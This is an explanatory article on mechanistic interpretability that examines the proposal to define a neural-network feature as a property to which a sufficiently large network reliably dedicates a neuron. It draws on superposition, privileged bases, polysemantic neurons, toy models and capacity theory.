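# Can a feature of a neural network be defined as what a large enough model gives its own neuron?

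## Neurons, directions and superposition

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. A reader can learn almost nothing about how the trained network works from a list of its weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to reverse-engineer the network by finding parts inside it, what each part tracks in the input, and how the parts combine to produce an output. They commonly say that networks represent "features", such as a curve in an image or the language of a text, but they do not agree on what a feature is. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and wrote with one of them in mind: a feature is a property of the input to which a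 sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Whether this works as a definition depends on what a neuron is and on why networks of ordinary size so often lack a separate neuron for each property.

### Layers and neurons

A network processes its input in layers. A typical layer takes the list of numbers the preceding layer produced, forms several weighted sums, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and then applies a nonlinear function to each result separately. One simple choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation vector. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector, taken just after such an elementwise nonlinearity, and the number at that coordinate is the neuron's activation.

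For example, a layer of three neurons could receive two numbers as input, the brightness of the left half of a picture and that of the right half. Neuron 1 computes left minus right, neuron 2 computes right minus left, and neuron 3 adds the two and subtracts 4. Each neuron then applies a ReLU. For a picture with brightness (2, 5), the sums are −3, 3 and 3, so the activation vector is (0, 3, 3). For (5, 2) it is (3, 0, 3), and for a dim picture, (1, 1), it is (0, 0, 0). Anyone who watched these neurons for a while could label them "brighter on the left", "brighter on the right" and "bright overall".

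Some neurons in real networks are nearly this easy to label. Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, clearly correspond to properties such as a curve at a certain angle. They add that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

### Properties as directions

Three activations are also the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. A network can represent a property by a shift along one of these axes or in any other direction. Suppose that French text shifts the activations of a three-neuron layer in the direction (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). If the text is French to degree 3, the activations rise by (2, 1, 2), and no single neuron represents French. A neuron in the next layer can still detect the property, because it takes a weighted sum of its inputs. With the weights 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3, it receives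 4/3 + 1/3 + 4/3 = 3, which is the original degree. Giving a property its own neuron is the special case in which the direction lies along one of the axes, such as (1, 0, 0).

Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if features correspond to directions in this way. Each feature i has a fixed direction Wᵢ, and when several features are present with values x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on continual learning, still uses this sum as its working assumption. Only the last step, from feature values to activations, has to be linear. The values themselves can depend on the input in complicated, nonlinear ways, as whether a text is French depends on its letters. The definition also takes the list of features as given, so whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to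 be, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper.

The best-known evidence for directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as though gender were one direction and royalty another. Directions also make sense in theory, because most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums. A later neuron can select a feature represented as a direction in a single step, whereas other formats would take several layers to decode.

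### Where a single coordinate can mean something

If any direction can represent a property, whether there is a reason to study single neurons depends on whether a nonlinearity is applied to each coordinate separately.

Suppose that one step of a network multiplies its input x by a matrix A, and the next step multiplies the result by a matrix B, with no other operation in between. The vector in the middle is h = Ax and the output is BAx. For any invertible matrix M, replacing A with MA and B with BM⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because BM⁻¹MAx = BAx. But the middle vector becomes Mh, whose coordinates are linear combinations of the old ones. If the second coordinate of h tracked a word's gender, a suitable M would spread that information over all the coordinates. Both networks compute the same function, so the function is no basis for preferring one set of axes to the other.

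The argument fails when there is a ReLU in the middle. Suppose the sums before the ReLU are (3, −1), so the activations are (3, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees gives roughly (2.83, 1.41). The ReLU leaves these unchanged because both are positive, so rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0), and the network computes something else. The only invertible matrices that can be applied before a ReLU and undone after it without changing the result are those that reorder the neurons or rescale them by positive factors. The architecture therefore makes the neuron axes special, and Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. They generally reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis. When a layer has one, there is a reason for features to line up with neurons, but no guarantee that they will.

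The transformer, the architecture of most current language models, contains both kinds of space. It carries one long vector, the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back through another, so the stream is the sum of the initial embedding and all the layers' outputs. Because no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the stream, the rotation argument applies and its coordinates are not neurons. The neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which alternate with the attention layers that move information between tokens. An MLP layer maps the stream's vector into a larger space, typically four times as wide, applies a nonlinearity to each coordinate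 there, and maps the result back down.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation argument on a model with 200 million parameters. They first replaced its normalisation step, which depends slightly on the choice of axes, with one that does not. Then they drew a random rotation and multiplied every matrix that touches the stream by it or by its inverse. The model's loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, barely changed, and by less than it does when the model is retrained from a different random seed. However, the coordinates of the stream in trained transformers do not look arbitrary. Some of them take values up to 20 times larger than any other, and in the typical layer of this model between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates showed such outliers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attribute the outliers to Adam, the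 training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately, so its updates depend on the existing axes. The follow-up *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation, since a model of 12 million parameters trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam had no privileged basis in its stream. The rotation argument therefore establishes that the coordinates of the stream need not mean anything, but training may still make some of them stand out by accident.

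In MLP layers, the choice of axes affects how many units are needed to account for a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, makes a verb agree with its subject in phrases like "The athlete that the managers like". They looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's preference for the right verb form when every other unit is fixed at its average. They needed about 100 times as many units when they used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as when they used the neurons, which come just before the linear map that produces that output. They hypothesise that neurons do better because they form a privileged basis. With an improved way of ranking units, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. This is good evidence that neurons are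 efficient units for describing this task, but the test did not examine what else those neurons do, so it doesn't show whether any of them responds to only one thing.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines polysemanticity more strictly, requiring both that the neuron activate highly for two distinct concepts and that changing its activation alter the model's behaviour with respect to both. Polysemantic neurons are common by either standard. Elhage and colleagues report that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 grows with depth, and that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic.

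Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons. People often confuse it with superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot all have their own axis. An example with two neurons is enough to show that polysemanticity and superposition are different.

Suppose a layer's nonlinearity allows negative values, as tanh does, and the layer represents feature A along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and feature B along the orthogonal direction (−0.6, 0.8). An input that contains A at strength 0.5 and no B gives the activations (0.4, 0.3), and one that contains B at 0.5 and no A gives (−0.3, 0.4). Neuron 2 is active in both cases, so someone who studies it alone will correctly call it polysemantic. Yet the layer has only two features to represent in its two dimensions, and it can represent both without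 interference. When both are present at 0.5, the activations are (0.1, 0.7). Weighting these by A's direction gives 0.08 + 0.42 = 0.5, and weighting them by B's gives −0.06 + 0.56 = 0.5, which recovers both strengths exactly. Rotating the axes by about 37 degrees would give each feature its own axis. The nonlinearity creates some pressure for training to align the features with neurons, but perhaps only weak pressure if A and B seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other.

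Three features can also share the same two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another: A along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). No rotation of the axes can give each feature its own axis. If A alone is present at strength 1, reading B by weighting the activations by B's direction gives −0.5, although B is absent. This error is called interference, and here a ReLU on the reading would remove it. A ReLU would not correct the readings for some other combinations. If B and C are both present at strength 1, the activations are (−1, 0), and each feature reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present at strength 1, the activations are (0, 0), the same as when none is present. Such a code is tolerable only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is seldom present and so they are very seldom present together.

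Elhage and colleagues define superposition using the matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions. The entries of WᵀW measure how strongly each direction overlaps with every other, and a linear representation exhibits superposition if WᵀW has no inverse. Reading every feature off along its own direction gives WᵀWx instead of the true values x, so if an inverse exists, one more linear step removes all the interference, even between directions that are not orthogonal. No inverse can exist when there are more features than dimensions. The test also catches two features that share one direction in a layer with dimensions to spare, a case that the usual gloss, "more features than dimensions", leaves out. Interference can be milder than in the three-feature case. A space of n dimensions holds only n exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal ones grows exponentially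 with n, so each pair of features in a wide layer may interfere only slightly.

When a layer has fewer neurons than features, some neurons must be polysemantic. But neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature, as the rotated pair shows. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. Elhage and colleagues (2021) calculated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the residual stream has about 100 times as many neurons before it as it has dimensions, and must serve about as many after it. Better axes are enough to separate the features in the rotated pair, but features in superposition require more directions than there are neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a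 few directions from a large learned set.

A neuron can be called monosemantic or polysemantic only after someone has decided what the features are. For example, a network that has to multiply two numbers x and y can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with some neurons that depend on x + y and others that depend on x − y. With the same weights, every one of these neurons is polysemantic if the features are x and y, but monosemantic if the features are their sum and difference.

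Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the brain. In a local code each stimulus has its own neuron, while in a distributed code many neurons together represent each stimulus. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, revisits Thorpe's 1989 example, in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes. For four shapes in four colours, a local code needs 16 neurons. Eight are enough if four represent shapes and four represent colours, and four are enough if each stimulus gets an arbitrary pattern of on and off. People call both smaller codes distributed, but Olah argues that the eight-neuron code composes independent features while the four-neuron code uses superposition, and that the two strategies compete for the same capacity. A property that can be decoded from a layer is not necessarily one of the features the layer is built from. For example, Olah points out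 that a weighted sum over the 16-neuron code can detect red, but he doubts that the code has a "red" feature.

### Property or part

The word "feature" is also ambiguous in another way in much of the literature. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that it can mean a component of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, or a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Recent papers still use the word in both senses. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, a feature is a pattern in the input data that some layer encodes, which is a content. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is any model representation that corresponds to a concept humans can interpret, which is a vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims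 to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among the things called features, all of them vehicles, and attributes the variety to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

The two senses go with different research questions. The first is which contents a model represents, for instance whether a language model tracks facts about its user. The second is which vehicles carry those contents, and when those vehicles align with single neurons. Answering one question may not answer the other. For example, a probe may show that a model has information about its user without showing which part of the network uses that information.

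The proposal about sufficiently large networks uses both senses of "feature". It defines a content, meaning a property of the input, but tests for that property by looking for a vehicle in a different, larger network than the one under study. If feature A from the rotated pair passes the test, then the direction (0.8, 0.6) in the small layer and a dedicated neuron in some larger model are two vehicles for the same content, and anyone who applies the definition has to be able to recognize that the content is the same.

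## What the definition says

### Three candidates

Elhage and colleagues wanted the word "feature" to cover all the properties that researchers had found neurons or directions responding to. In vision models these include curves, dog heads, cars and famous people. In language models they include the difference between singular and plural, and which language a word belongs to when several languages share it. It was hard to say what makes all of these properties features, so they considered three working definitions.

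The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Ilyas and colleagues used the word this way in a 2019 paper on adversarial examples. Elhage and colleagues object that this definition is too broad. Suppose one function measures how strongly a picture shows a cat, and another how strongly it shows a car. Then cat + car and cat − car are also functions of the picture, but they look like mixtures of features. The mixtures contain the same information as the originals, since half their sum is cat and half their difference is car, so there is no reason to prefer cat and car based on information alone. Elhage and colleagues instead point to their observation that the same features form reliably in different models, as though they were basic units for reasoning about the data.

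Another candidate definition restricts features to properties that humans can understand, which covers all the familiar examples. However, AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist understands yet, and Elhage and colleagues want to count that as a feature. The restriction would also make features depend on human knowledge, since the structure would become a feature once chemists understood it, even though the network had not changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still ties features to concepts but leaves their mathematical form open.

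Under the large-model definition, the remaining candidate, features are properties of the input that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". Curves qualify because curve detectors recur across sophisticated vision models. AlphaFold's unknown chemistry could qualify too, because a neuron can respond to a structure that nobody has named. The sum cat + car is not a feature if large networks reliably have one neuron for cats and another for cars, and none for the sum. But if large networks trained to multiply x and y reliably had neurons for x + y and x − y, the sum and the difference would be features, and x and y might not be.

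Elhage and colleagues relied on this definition in their experiments. In most of these experiments, the input to a small network is a list of numbers that stands for the activations of an imagined larger network, in which every feature has its own neuron. Still, they called the definition "slightly circular", said that they "aren't overly attached to it", and warned against settling on any definition too early. Two years later, one of them, Wattenberg, wrote with Viégas in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) that the literature has no consensus definition. They paraphrase the large-model one as what an infinitely large network might devote a single neuron to. Their version replaces "sufficiently" with "infinitely" and "reliably" with "might", and both changes affect what counts as a feature.

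### "Neuron" and "dedicate"

A neuron is a coordinate in a privileged basis, so the definition asks for more than a dimension of a feature's own. A measure called feature dimensionality makes the difference visible. Elhage and colleagues used it on their toy models, and Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, adapted it to the layers of ordinary networks. For feature i it is

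Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is the feature's direction Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i. The value is 1 when no other feature overlaps with i, and it is near 0 when i shares its space with many others or the network barely represents it. For three features at 120 degrees in a plane, each scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. For the rotated pair, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), each scores 1, although neither has a neuron. A network could therefore have room for every feature, keep them all free of interference, and still provide no evidence that any of them is a feature in the large-model sense.

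A neuron can be more or less "dedicated" to a feature. In small networks that compute absolute values, Elhage and colleagues found many neurons with a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for a few others. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from its main feature, but its weaker ones come from a mixture of features. They note that researchers had seen the same pattern in language models. Anyone who labels a neuron only from the inputs that activate it most will therefore tend to overestimate how dedicated it is.

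In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) measure how isolated a feature is by taking the neuron most aligned with it and dividing the variance that comes from the feature by the variance that comes from all other features. A ratio of 9 means that the feature accounts for 90 percent of the neuron's variance. In their theoretical model, a feature counts as isolated if this ratio reaches a threshold τ, which they set above 1 so that no neuron can count for two features. The large-model definition does not determine how far above 1 τ should be.

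Wattenberg and Viégas point out that some features concern intermediate processing or the output, like a command to open the mouth in an animal. The phrase "property of the input" does not exclude these features, because everything a network computes depends on its input. However, "this network is about to write *cat*" is true of different inputs for different networks, so it is unclear what would count as a larger network's neuron for the same property.

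### "Reliably"

One network could have a neuron for a property by accident, so "reliably" has to refer to many networks. The definition does not specify what these networks must have in common, though their architecture, training data, objective and random seed can all affect whether a property gets its own neuron in a network of a given size.

The toy models provide examples of each. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, and varied only how often the features occurred in the data. Every neuron was monosemantic when each feature was present in at least 30 percent of inputs, and highly polysemantic when each was present in one input in a thousand. Changing the objective to penalize the absolute size of the hidden activations removes superposition from their simple models, but raises the loss. In comments published with *Toy Models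 of Superposition*, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that some activation functions seem to produce more polysemanticity than others. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the smallest of the models exactly and found settings in which the loss has two separate minima, so two training runs that differ only in their seed could end with different representations.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study a network that learns to classify inputs generated by hidden variables, using a linear readout from a layer of activations. The labels determine how many independent combinations of the variables matter. The paper proves that if the layer has at least that many neurons, the best possible network represents those combinations linearly. But each neuron may still carry an arbitrary mixture of variables, and the loss does not constrain any leftover dimensions. Having enough neurons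 therefore does not guarantee that each variable gets its own. To prove that each neuron carries exactly one variable, Zhou and Klindt assume that the variables are non-negative with exponential distributions, that there are exactly as many neurons as variables, that activations cannot be negative, that each activation has fixed variance, and that training favours small activations.

The cat and car example shows why these assumptions work. Suppose the strengths of cat and car vary independently, each with an exponential distribution of mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron for cat alone has an average squared activation of 2, the variance plus the square of the mean. A neuron for (cat + car)/√2 also has variance 1, but its mean is √2, so its average squared activation is 3. A neuron for (cat − car)/√2 would have to be negative whenever car is stronger than cat, but a ReLU's output is never negative.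 Separate neurons minimize the average squared activation, so under these conditions the intuition that cat + car is a mixture follows from a theorem.

The result can fail when its conditions don't hold. Zhou and Klindt trained networks in four settings, with ten random seeds each and always as many neurons as variables. In every setting, the networks recovered the variables almost perfectly up to mixing. They learned to give each variable its own neuron only when the variables were sparse and non-negative and the layer had a ReLU, and even then they learned it slowly. Networks without the ReLU, and networks whose hidden variables lay on a sphere, still mixed several variables in each neuron. The theorem also covers only layers with exactly as many neurons as variables, so it does not establish what happens in larger ones.

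If the definition requires a dedicated neuron under every architecture, dataset and objective, almost nothing would qualify as a feature. A network trained only on text about tax law, for example, has no use for a curve detector. If the conditions are fixed instead, a property is a feature only relative to them, and two researchers who use different training data can disagree about whether something is a feature without either being wrong. Elhage and colleagues fix the conditions informally when they say that curves are features because vision models reliably detect them.

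### "Sufficiently large"

Göring and colleagues quote the definition and object that nobody knows when a network is sufficiently large. It is also unclear whether to measure size by neurons or by computation, and the two can differ. Elhage and colleagues discuss mixture-of-experts models, which use only some blocks of their neurons on each input and so can have several times as many neurons for a similar amount of computation.

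In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues say that something is a feature if there is a large enough model size at which it gets a dedicated neuron, and they compare this to an epsilon-delta definition. This can be read in two ways. Let D(P, N) be the claim that networks with N neurons, trained under fixed conditions, reliably have a neuron dedicated to property P.

- **Some-size reading:** P is a feature if there is a size N for which D(P, N) is true.
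- **Threshold reading:** P is a feature if there is a size N₀ such that D(P, N) is true for every N ≥ N₀.

The readings differ on properties that have a neuron in models of some sizes but not in larger ones. If medium-sized vision models had a neuron for dogs, while larger ones had only neurons for particular breeds, "dog" would be a feature on the some-size reading but not on the threshold reading. Taken literally, the footnote states the some-size reading. But it also says that a feature should "eventually" have a neuron, and that curve detectors count because they appear across a range of models above some minimal size. Both statements fit the threshold reading better.

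The readings also differ in how far experiments can settle whether P is a feature. On the some-size reading, finding that networks of one size reliably give P its own neuron confirms that P is a feature, but no number of failures can refute the claim, because a larger network might still have such a neuron. On the threshold reading, no finite set of experiments can strictly confirm or refute the claim. Success at many sizes in a row, as with curves, supports it as repeated observation supports any generalisation.

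The comparison with epsilon and delta also shows why the order of "for every feature" and "there is a size" matters. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … approaches zero because, for every tolerance, there is a point after which all the terms are smaller than that tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.1 that point is the tenth term, and for 0.001 it is the thousandth. No single point works for every tolerance, because no term is zero. In the same way, each feature can have a model size at which it gets a neuron without there being one size at which every feature has one.

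In their theoretical model, Dravid and colleagues rank features by importance and assume that the importance of the r-th feature falls off as r^(−β), with β greater than 1. They derive that the number of features with a dedicated neuron grows as N^(1/β) in a network of N neurons. With β = 2, it grows as √N. If it is exactly √N, a network of 10,000 neurons has dedicated neurons for 100 features, and a network of 1,000,000 has them for 1,000. The feature ranked 500th has its own neuron in every network of 250,000 neurons or more, so it satisfies even the threshold reading. But the share of neurons that are dedicated falls from 1 percent in the smaller network to 0.1 percent in the larger. The model also assumes that a network always represents more features than it has neurons, so at every size some features lack a dedicated neuron.

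This depends on there being infinitely many features. If there were finitely many and each had a threshold, any network larger than the largest threshold would have a neuron for every feature. On the some-size reading, even a finite number of features wouldn't guarantee such a network, because two features might have their neurons only at different sizes. Elhage and colleagues often imagine infinitely many features whose importance approaches zero, in which case there may be no largest threshold. They say in the footnote that, as far as they understand, arbitrarily large models can still have a large fraction of their features in superposition. The paraphrase by Wattenberg and Viégas obscures this, because an infinitely large network might have a neuron for every feature even if no finite network does.

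The same model can be used to estimate how much the vagueness of "dedicate" matters. The number of features that pass is proportional to (1 + τ)^(−1/β). With β = 2, raising the threshold τ from 3 to 99, which means requiring 99 percent of the variance instead of 75 percent, cuts that number to a fifth. A given feature still qualifies, but only in a network 25 times as large. If real networks behave like this, the choice of τ has little effect on what counts as a feature in principle, but a large effect on which features anyone can observe in an existing network.

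### Whether the definition is circular

Elhage and colleagues do not explain why they call the definition slightly circular. The most likely reason is that applying it seems to require already knowing which properties are features. To show that a property is a feature, a researcher has to find a large network with a neuron dedicated to it, and to show that the neuron is dedicated, the researcher has to show that it responds to only one feature.

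The definition itself requires finding a neuron, so that requirement is not in dispute. The step from "dedicated" to "one feature" holds if "dedicated" means that a single feature explains almost all of the neuron's activation. But then the definition of "feature" implicitly uses the word "feature", and whether a neuron counts as dedicated depends on the choice of features, as it did for the neurons that track x + y and x − y.

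The weak point of the argument is the claim that the researcher needs a list of features beforehand. One can check whether a neuron recurs in independently trained networks without such a list. Dravid and colleagues feed the same inputs to two models, correlate every neuron of one with every neuron of the other, and keep the pairs in which each neuron is the other's closest match. Nobody has to say what a neuron responds to. Untrained networks yield hardly any matches, so the matches are not just an artifact of the procedure. One can then restate the definition without the troublesome word and without circularity: a feature is whatever property a neuron's activation tracks, if a neuron with nearly the same activations recurs in all sufficiently large networks trained under the given conditions.

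The restated definition has a drawback, because a neuron that recurs across networks may still respond to a mixture of concepts. If every large network had a neuron for "cat or car", that mixture would count as a feature. Dravid and colleagues expect mixtures to differ from network to network and therefore to match poorly. That is plausible, but it is an assumption of their model. To test whether the recurring neurons of vision models are monosemantic, they showed the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most and asked whether the responses reflected a single coherent visual feature. This test relies on concepts that humans recognise, which the large-model definition was supposed to avoid. The other option is to accept whatever recurs as a feature, and to stop calling "cat or car" a mixture if networks reliably have a neuron for it. A smaller problem is that a neuron's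 closest match may still be a poor one, so a strict test would also need a minimum correlation.

The footnote is also circular in a second, less obvious way. Elhage and colleagues write that any given feature should eventually get a dedicated neuron, provided that the curve of feature importance isn't flat. If features were by definition the properties that get neurons, this condition would be unnecessary. The claim makes sense only if "feature" already means a unit that a network represents, with or without a dedicated neuron. This does no harm in the toy models, because Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, but nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model.

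### Features seen only in superposition

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the definition's largest practical limitation in the footnote. They say that it can help establish that curve detectors are features, but that it doesn't help with the much more common case of features that researchers have only hypothesised or observed in superposition. If a property has so far appeared only in polysemantic neurons, they can only hope that a sufficiently large model would have a neuron for it.

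Elhage and colleagues' example of rare knowledge shows that a model may have to be very large before it gives a feature its own neuron. Large language models have information about people of very modest prominence, presumably more such people than the models have neurons. Elhage and colleagues remark that these people include several of themselves, although their names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens of text. Suppose a model represents one of these researchers by a direction spread over many polysemantic neurons. To test whether this direction is a feature, someone would have to train larger models without knowing in advance how large they must be, and failure to find a suitable neuron at any size would leave the question open. Even if a suitable neuron appeared, the matching procedure of Dravid and colleagues could not link it to the direction in the smaller model,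 since the procedure only compares single neurons with each other.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that a model trained to have no superposition would be useful even if it performed badly, because researchers could treat its neurons as the true features when studying ordinary models. But such a model would have a different objective from ordinary ones, and changing the objective can change which properties have neurons. So for most features that interpretability researchers discuss, the claim that a larger network would have a neuron for them currently rests on the theoretical argument that a network with enough room gains more by isolating an important feature than by mixing it with others.

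## Why an important feature should eventually get its own neuron

Elhage and colleagues never set this argument out in full, but its steps are easy to reconstruct from their paper.

1. A layer has a limited number of neurons, fewer than the features that would be useful to it.
2. Features that share neurons interfere with each other, and interference raises the loss.
3. Features differ in importance, that is, in how much representing them well reduces the loss.
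4. Training gives room in the layer to whichever features reduce the loss most.
5. A wider layer has more room, so features further down the order of importance get neurons of their own. Any given feature therefore gets one at some width.

These steps are easiest to check in toy models, because the experimenter chose the features and can look up where the model represents each one.

### Five features in two dimensions

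The toy model of Elhage and colleagues receives a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers and then rebuilds it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

As before, the columns of W are the feature directions, and WᵀWx reads every feature off along its own. The bias b and the ReLU then correct some of the errors in these readings. Training adjusts W and b to minimise

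L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. An error on a feature of importance 2 costs twice as much as the same error on a feature of importance 1.

Elhage and colleagues trained this network on five features of different importance, but gave it only two dimensions to represent them. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and left out the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it represented the four most important features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions, and left out only the fifth. At 90 percent sparsity, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

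Antipodal pairs work because of the ReLU. Suppose A has the direction 1 and B the direction −1. If A is present at strength 0.8 and B is absent, h is 0.8. The reading for B is −0.8, which the ReLU turns into 0, the correct value. If B is also present, at strength 0.3, h is 0.5. A then reads as 0.5 and B as 0, so both readings are off by 0.3. The pair causes errors only when both members are present.

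For inputs that contain a single feature at full strength, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into two sums:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The first sum falls as more features get a direction of full length. The second is interference, and the ReLU keeps negative overlaps from adding to it. Without the ReLU, negative overlaps would add as much to it as positive ones, and Elhage and colleagues show that such a network never gains by representing more than m features. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a positive overlap of about 0.31. A small negative bias removes part of the resulting error, and slightly longer directions make up for what the bias subtracts from the correct reading.

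Rarer features interfere less when they share neurons, because fewer inputs contain several of them. With five features, two or more are present in 26 percent of inputs at 80 percent sparsity, but in 8 percent at 90 percent sparsity.

In a larger version, with 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features started sharing dimensions first as sparsity rose, and the most important ones were affected only gradually, which fits the argument. But at high sparsity every feature shared dimensions, including the most important one, so importance alone doesn't guarantee a feature its own dimension in a network of a given size.

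### Ignoring, sharing or dedicating

To find out when a feature gets a dimension, Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features and one dimension. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. The network can ignore the second feature (W = (1, 0)), ignore the first (W = (0, 1)), or store both as an antipodal pair (W = (1, −1)).

One can work out the three losses by hand. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present.

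- **Ignoring the second feature** costs I(p/3 − p²/4). The best the network can do is to output the feature's average every time, so the loss is the feature's variance times its importance.
- **Ignoring the first feature** costs p/3 − p²/4, for the same reason.
- **Sharing**, with a bias of zero, costs (1 + I)p²/6. Both features are present with probability p². Each reading is then off by the smaller of the two strengths, and the square of that number averages 1/6.

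Sharing has the lowest loss of the three when I lies between 2p/(4 − 5p) and (4 − 5p)/(2p). If each feature is present in half of all inputs, this range runs from 0.67 to 1.5. If each is present in a tenth, it runs from 0.057 to 17.5, so the second feature has to be more than 17.5 times as important as the first to get the dimension to itself. When p is above 4/7, sharing is never best.

The best solution changes abruptly at these boundaries. The second feature has no direction just below the lower boundary but has one of full length just above it. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They trained ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity, discarded the one with the highest loss, and found the same three regions in the average of the rest.

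However, McGrath solved this case exactly, without the biases, and found that one of the transitions is gradual. He also found a region that the three candidates don't cover, where both features are common and important. There, the best weights are both about 0.71, so the single dimension carries a mixture of the two features.

### From a dimension to a neuron

The large-model definition requires a neuron, but the hidden layer h has none in the strict sense because no nonlinearity acts on it. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with h = ReLU(Wx), using ten features and five neurons.

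When features were present in at least half of the inputs, all five neurons were monosemantic. At 20 to 50 percent, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the next three shared the other two. At 12 percent only one neuron was still monosemantic, and at 5 to 8 percent none were. As features became rarer, the most important ones again kept their own representation longer than the others did, this time in individual neurons.

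This experiment has two weaknesses. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss, so a typical training run can look less tidy. The task also doesn't need the hidden ReLU. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes it positive, which moves the neurons into the range where a ReLU changes nothing. The networks that compute absolute values are a better test, because they can't do their task without the nonlinearity. In those networks too, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic.

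None of these experiments tracks one feature as the network gets wider. Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance, and they list as an open question whether superposition would go away with enough scale. Getting from "important features are the last to share" to "every feature eventually stops sharing" requires a theory of how added width affects sharing.

### Capacity and its price

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, supply one. They treat the layer's dimensions as a limited resource divided among features. A feature's capacity, Cᵢ, is the fraction of a dimension it receives, and its formula is equivalent to the one given earlier for feature dimensionality. Each Cᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and their sum cannot exceed the number of dimensions, D.

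If more capacity never raises the loss, the best network uses all of it. For every feature that shares a dimension with others, the last bit of capacity must lower the loss at the same rate, λ. If it lowered the loss more for A than for B, moving a little capacity from B to A would reduce the total loss. A feature gets a full dimension if even its last bit of capacity lowers the loss at a rate above λ, and no capacity if even its first bit would lower it at a rate below λ.

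Whether features share dimensions depends on whether capacity has diminishing or increasing returns. With diminishing returns, the first half of a dimension is worth more to a feature than the second half, so splitting the dimension between two features can be better than giving it all to one. With increasing returns, giving one feature the whole dimension is better, so every feature ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1. Scherlis and colleagues found diminishing returns for sparse features and increasing returns for dense ones, which explains why features share dimensions only when they are sparse enough.

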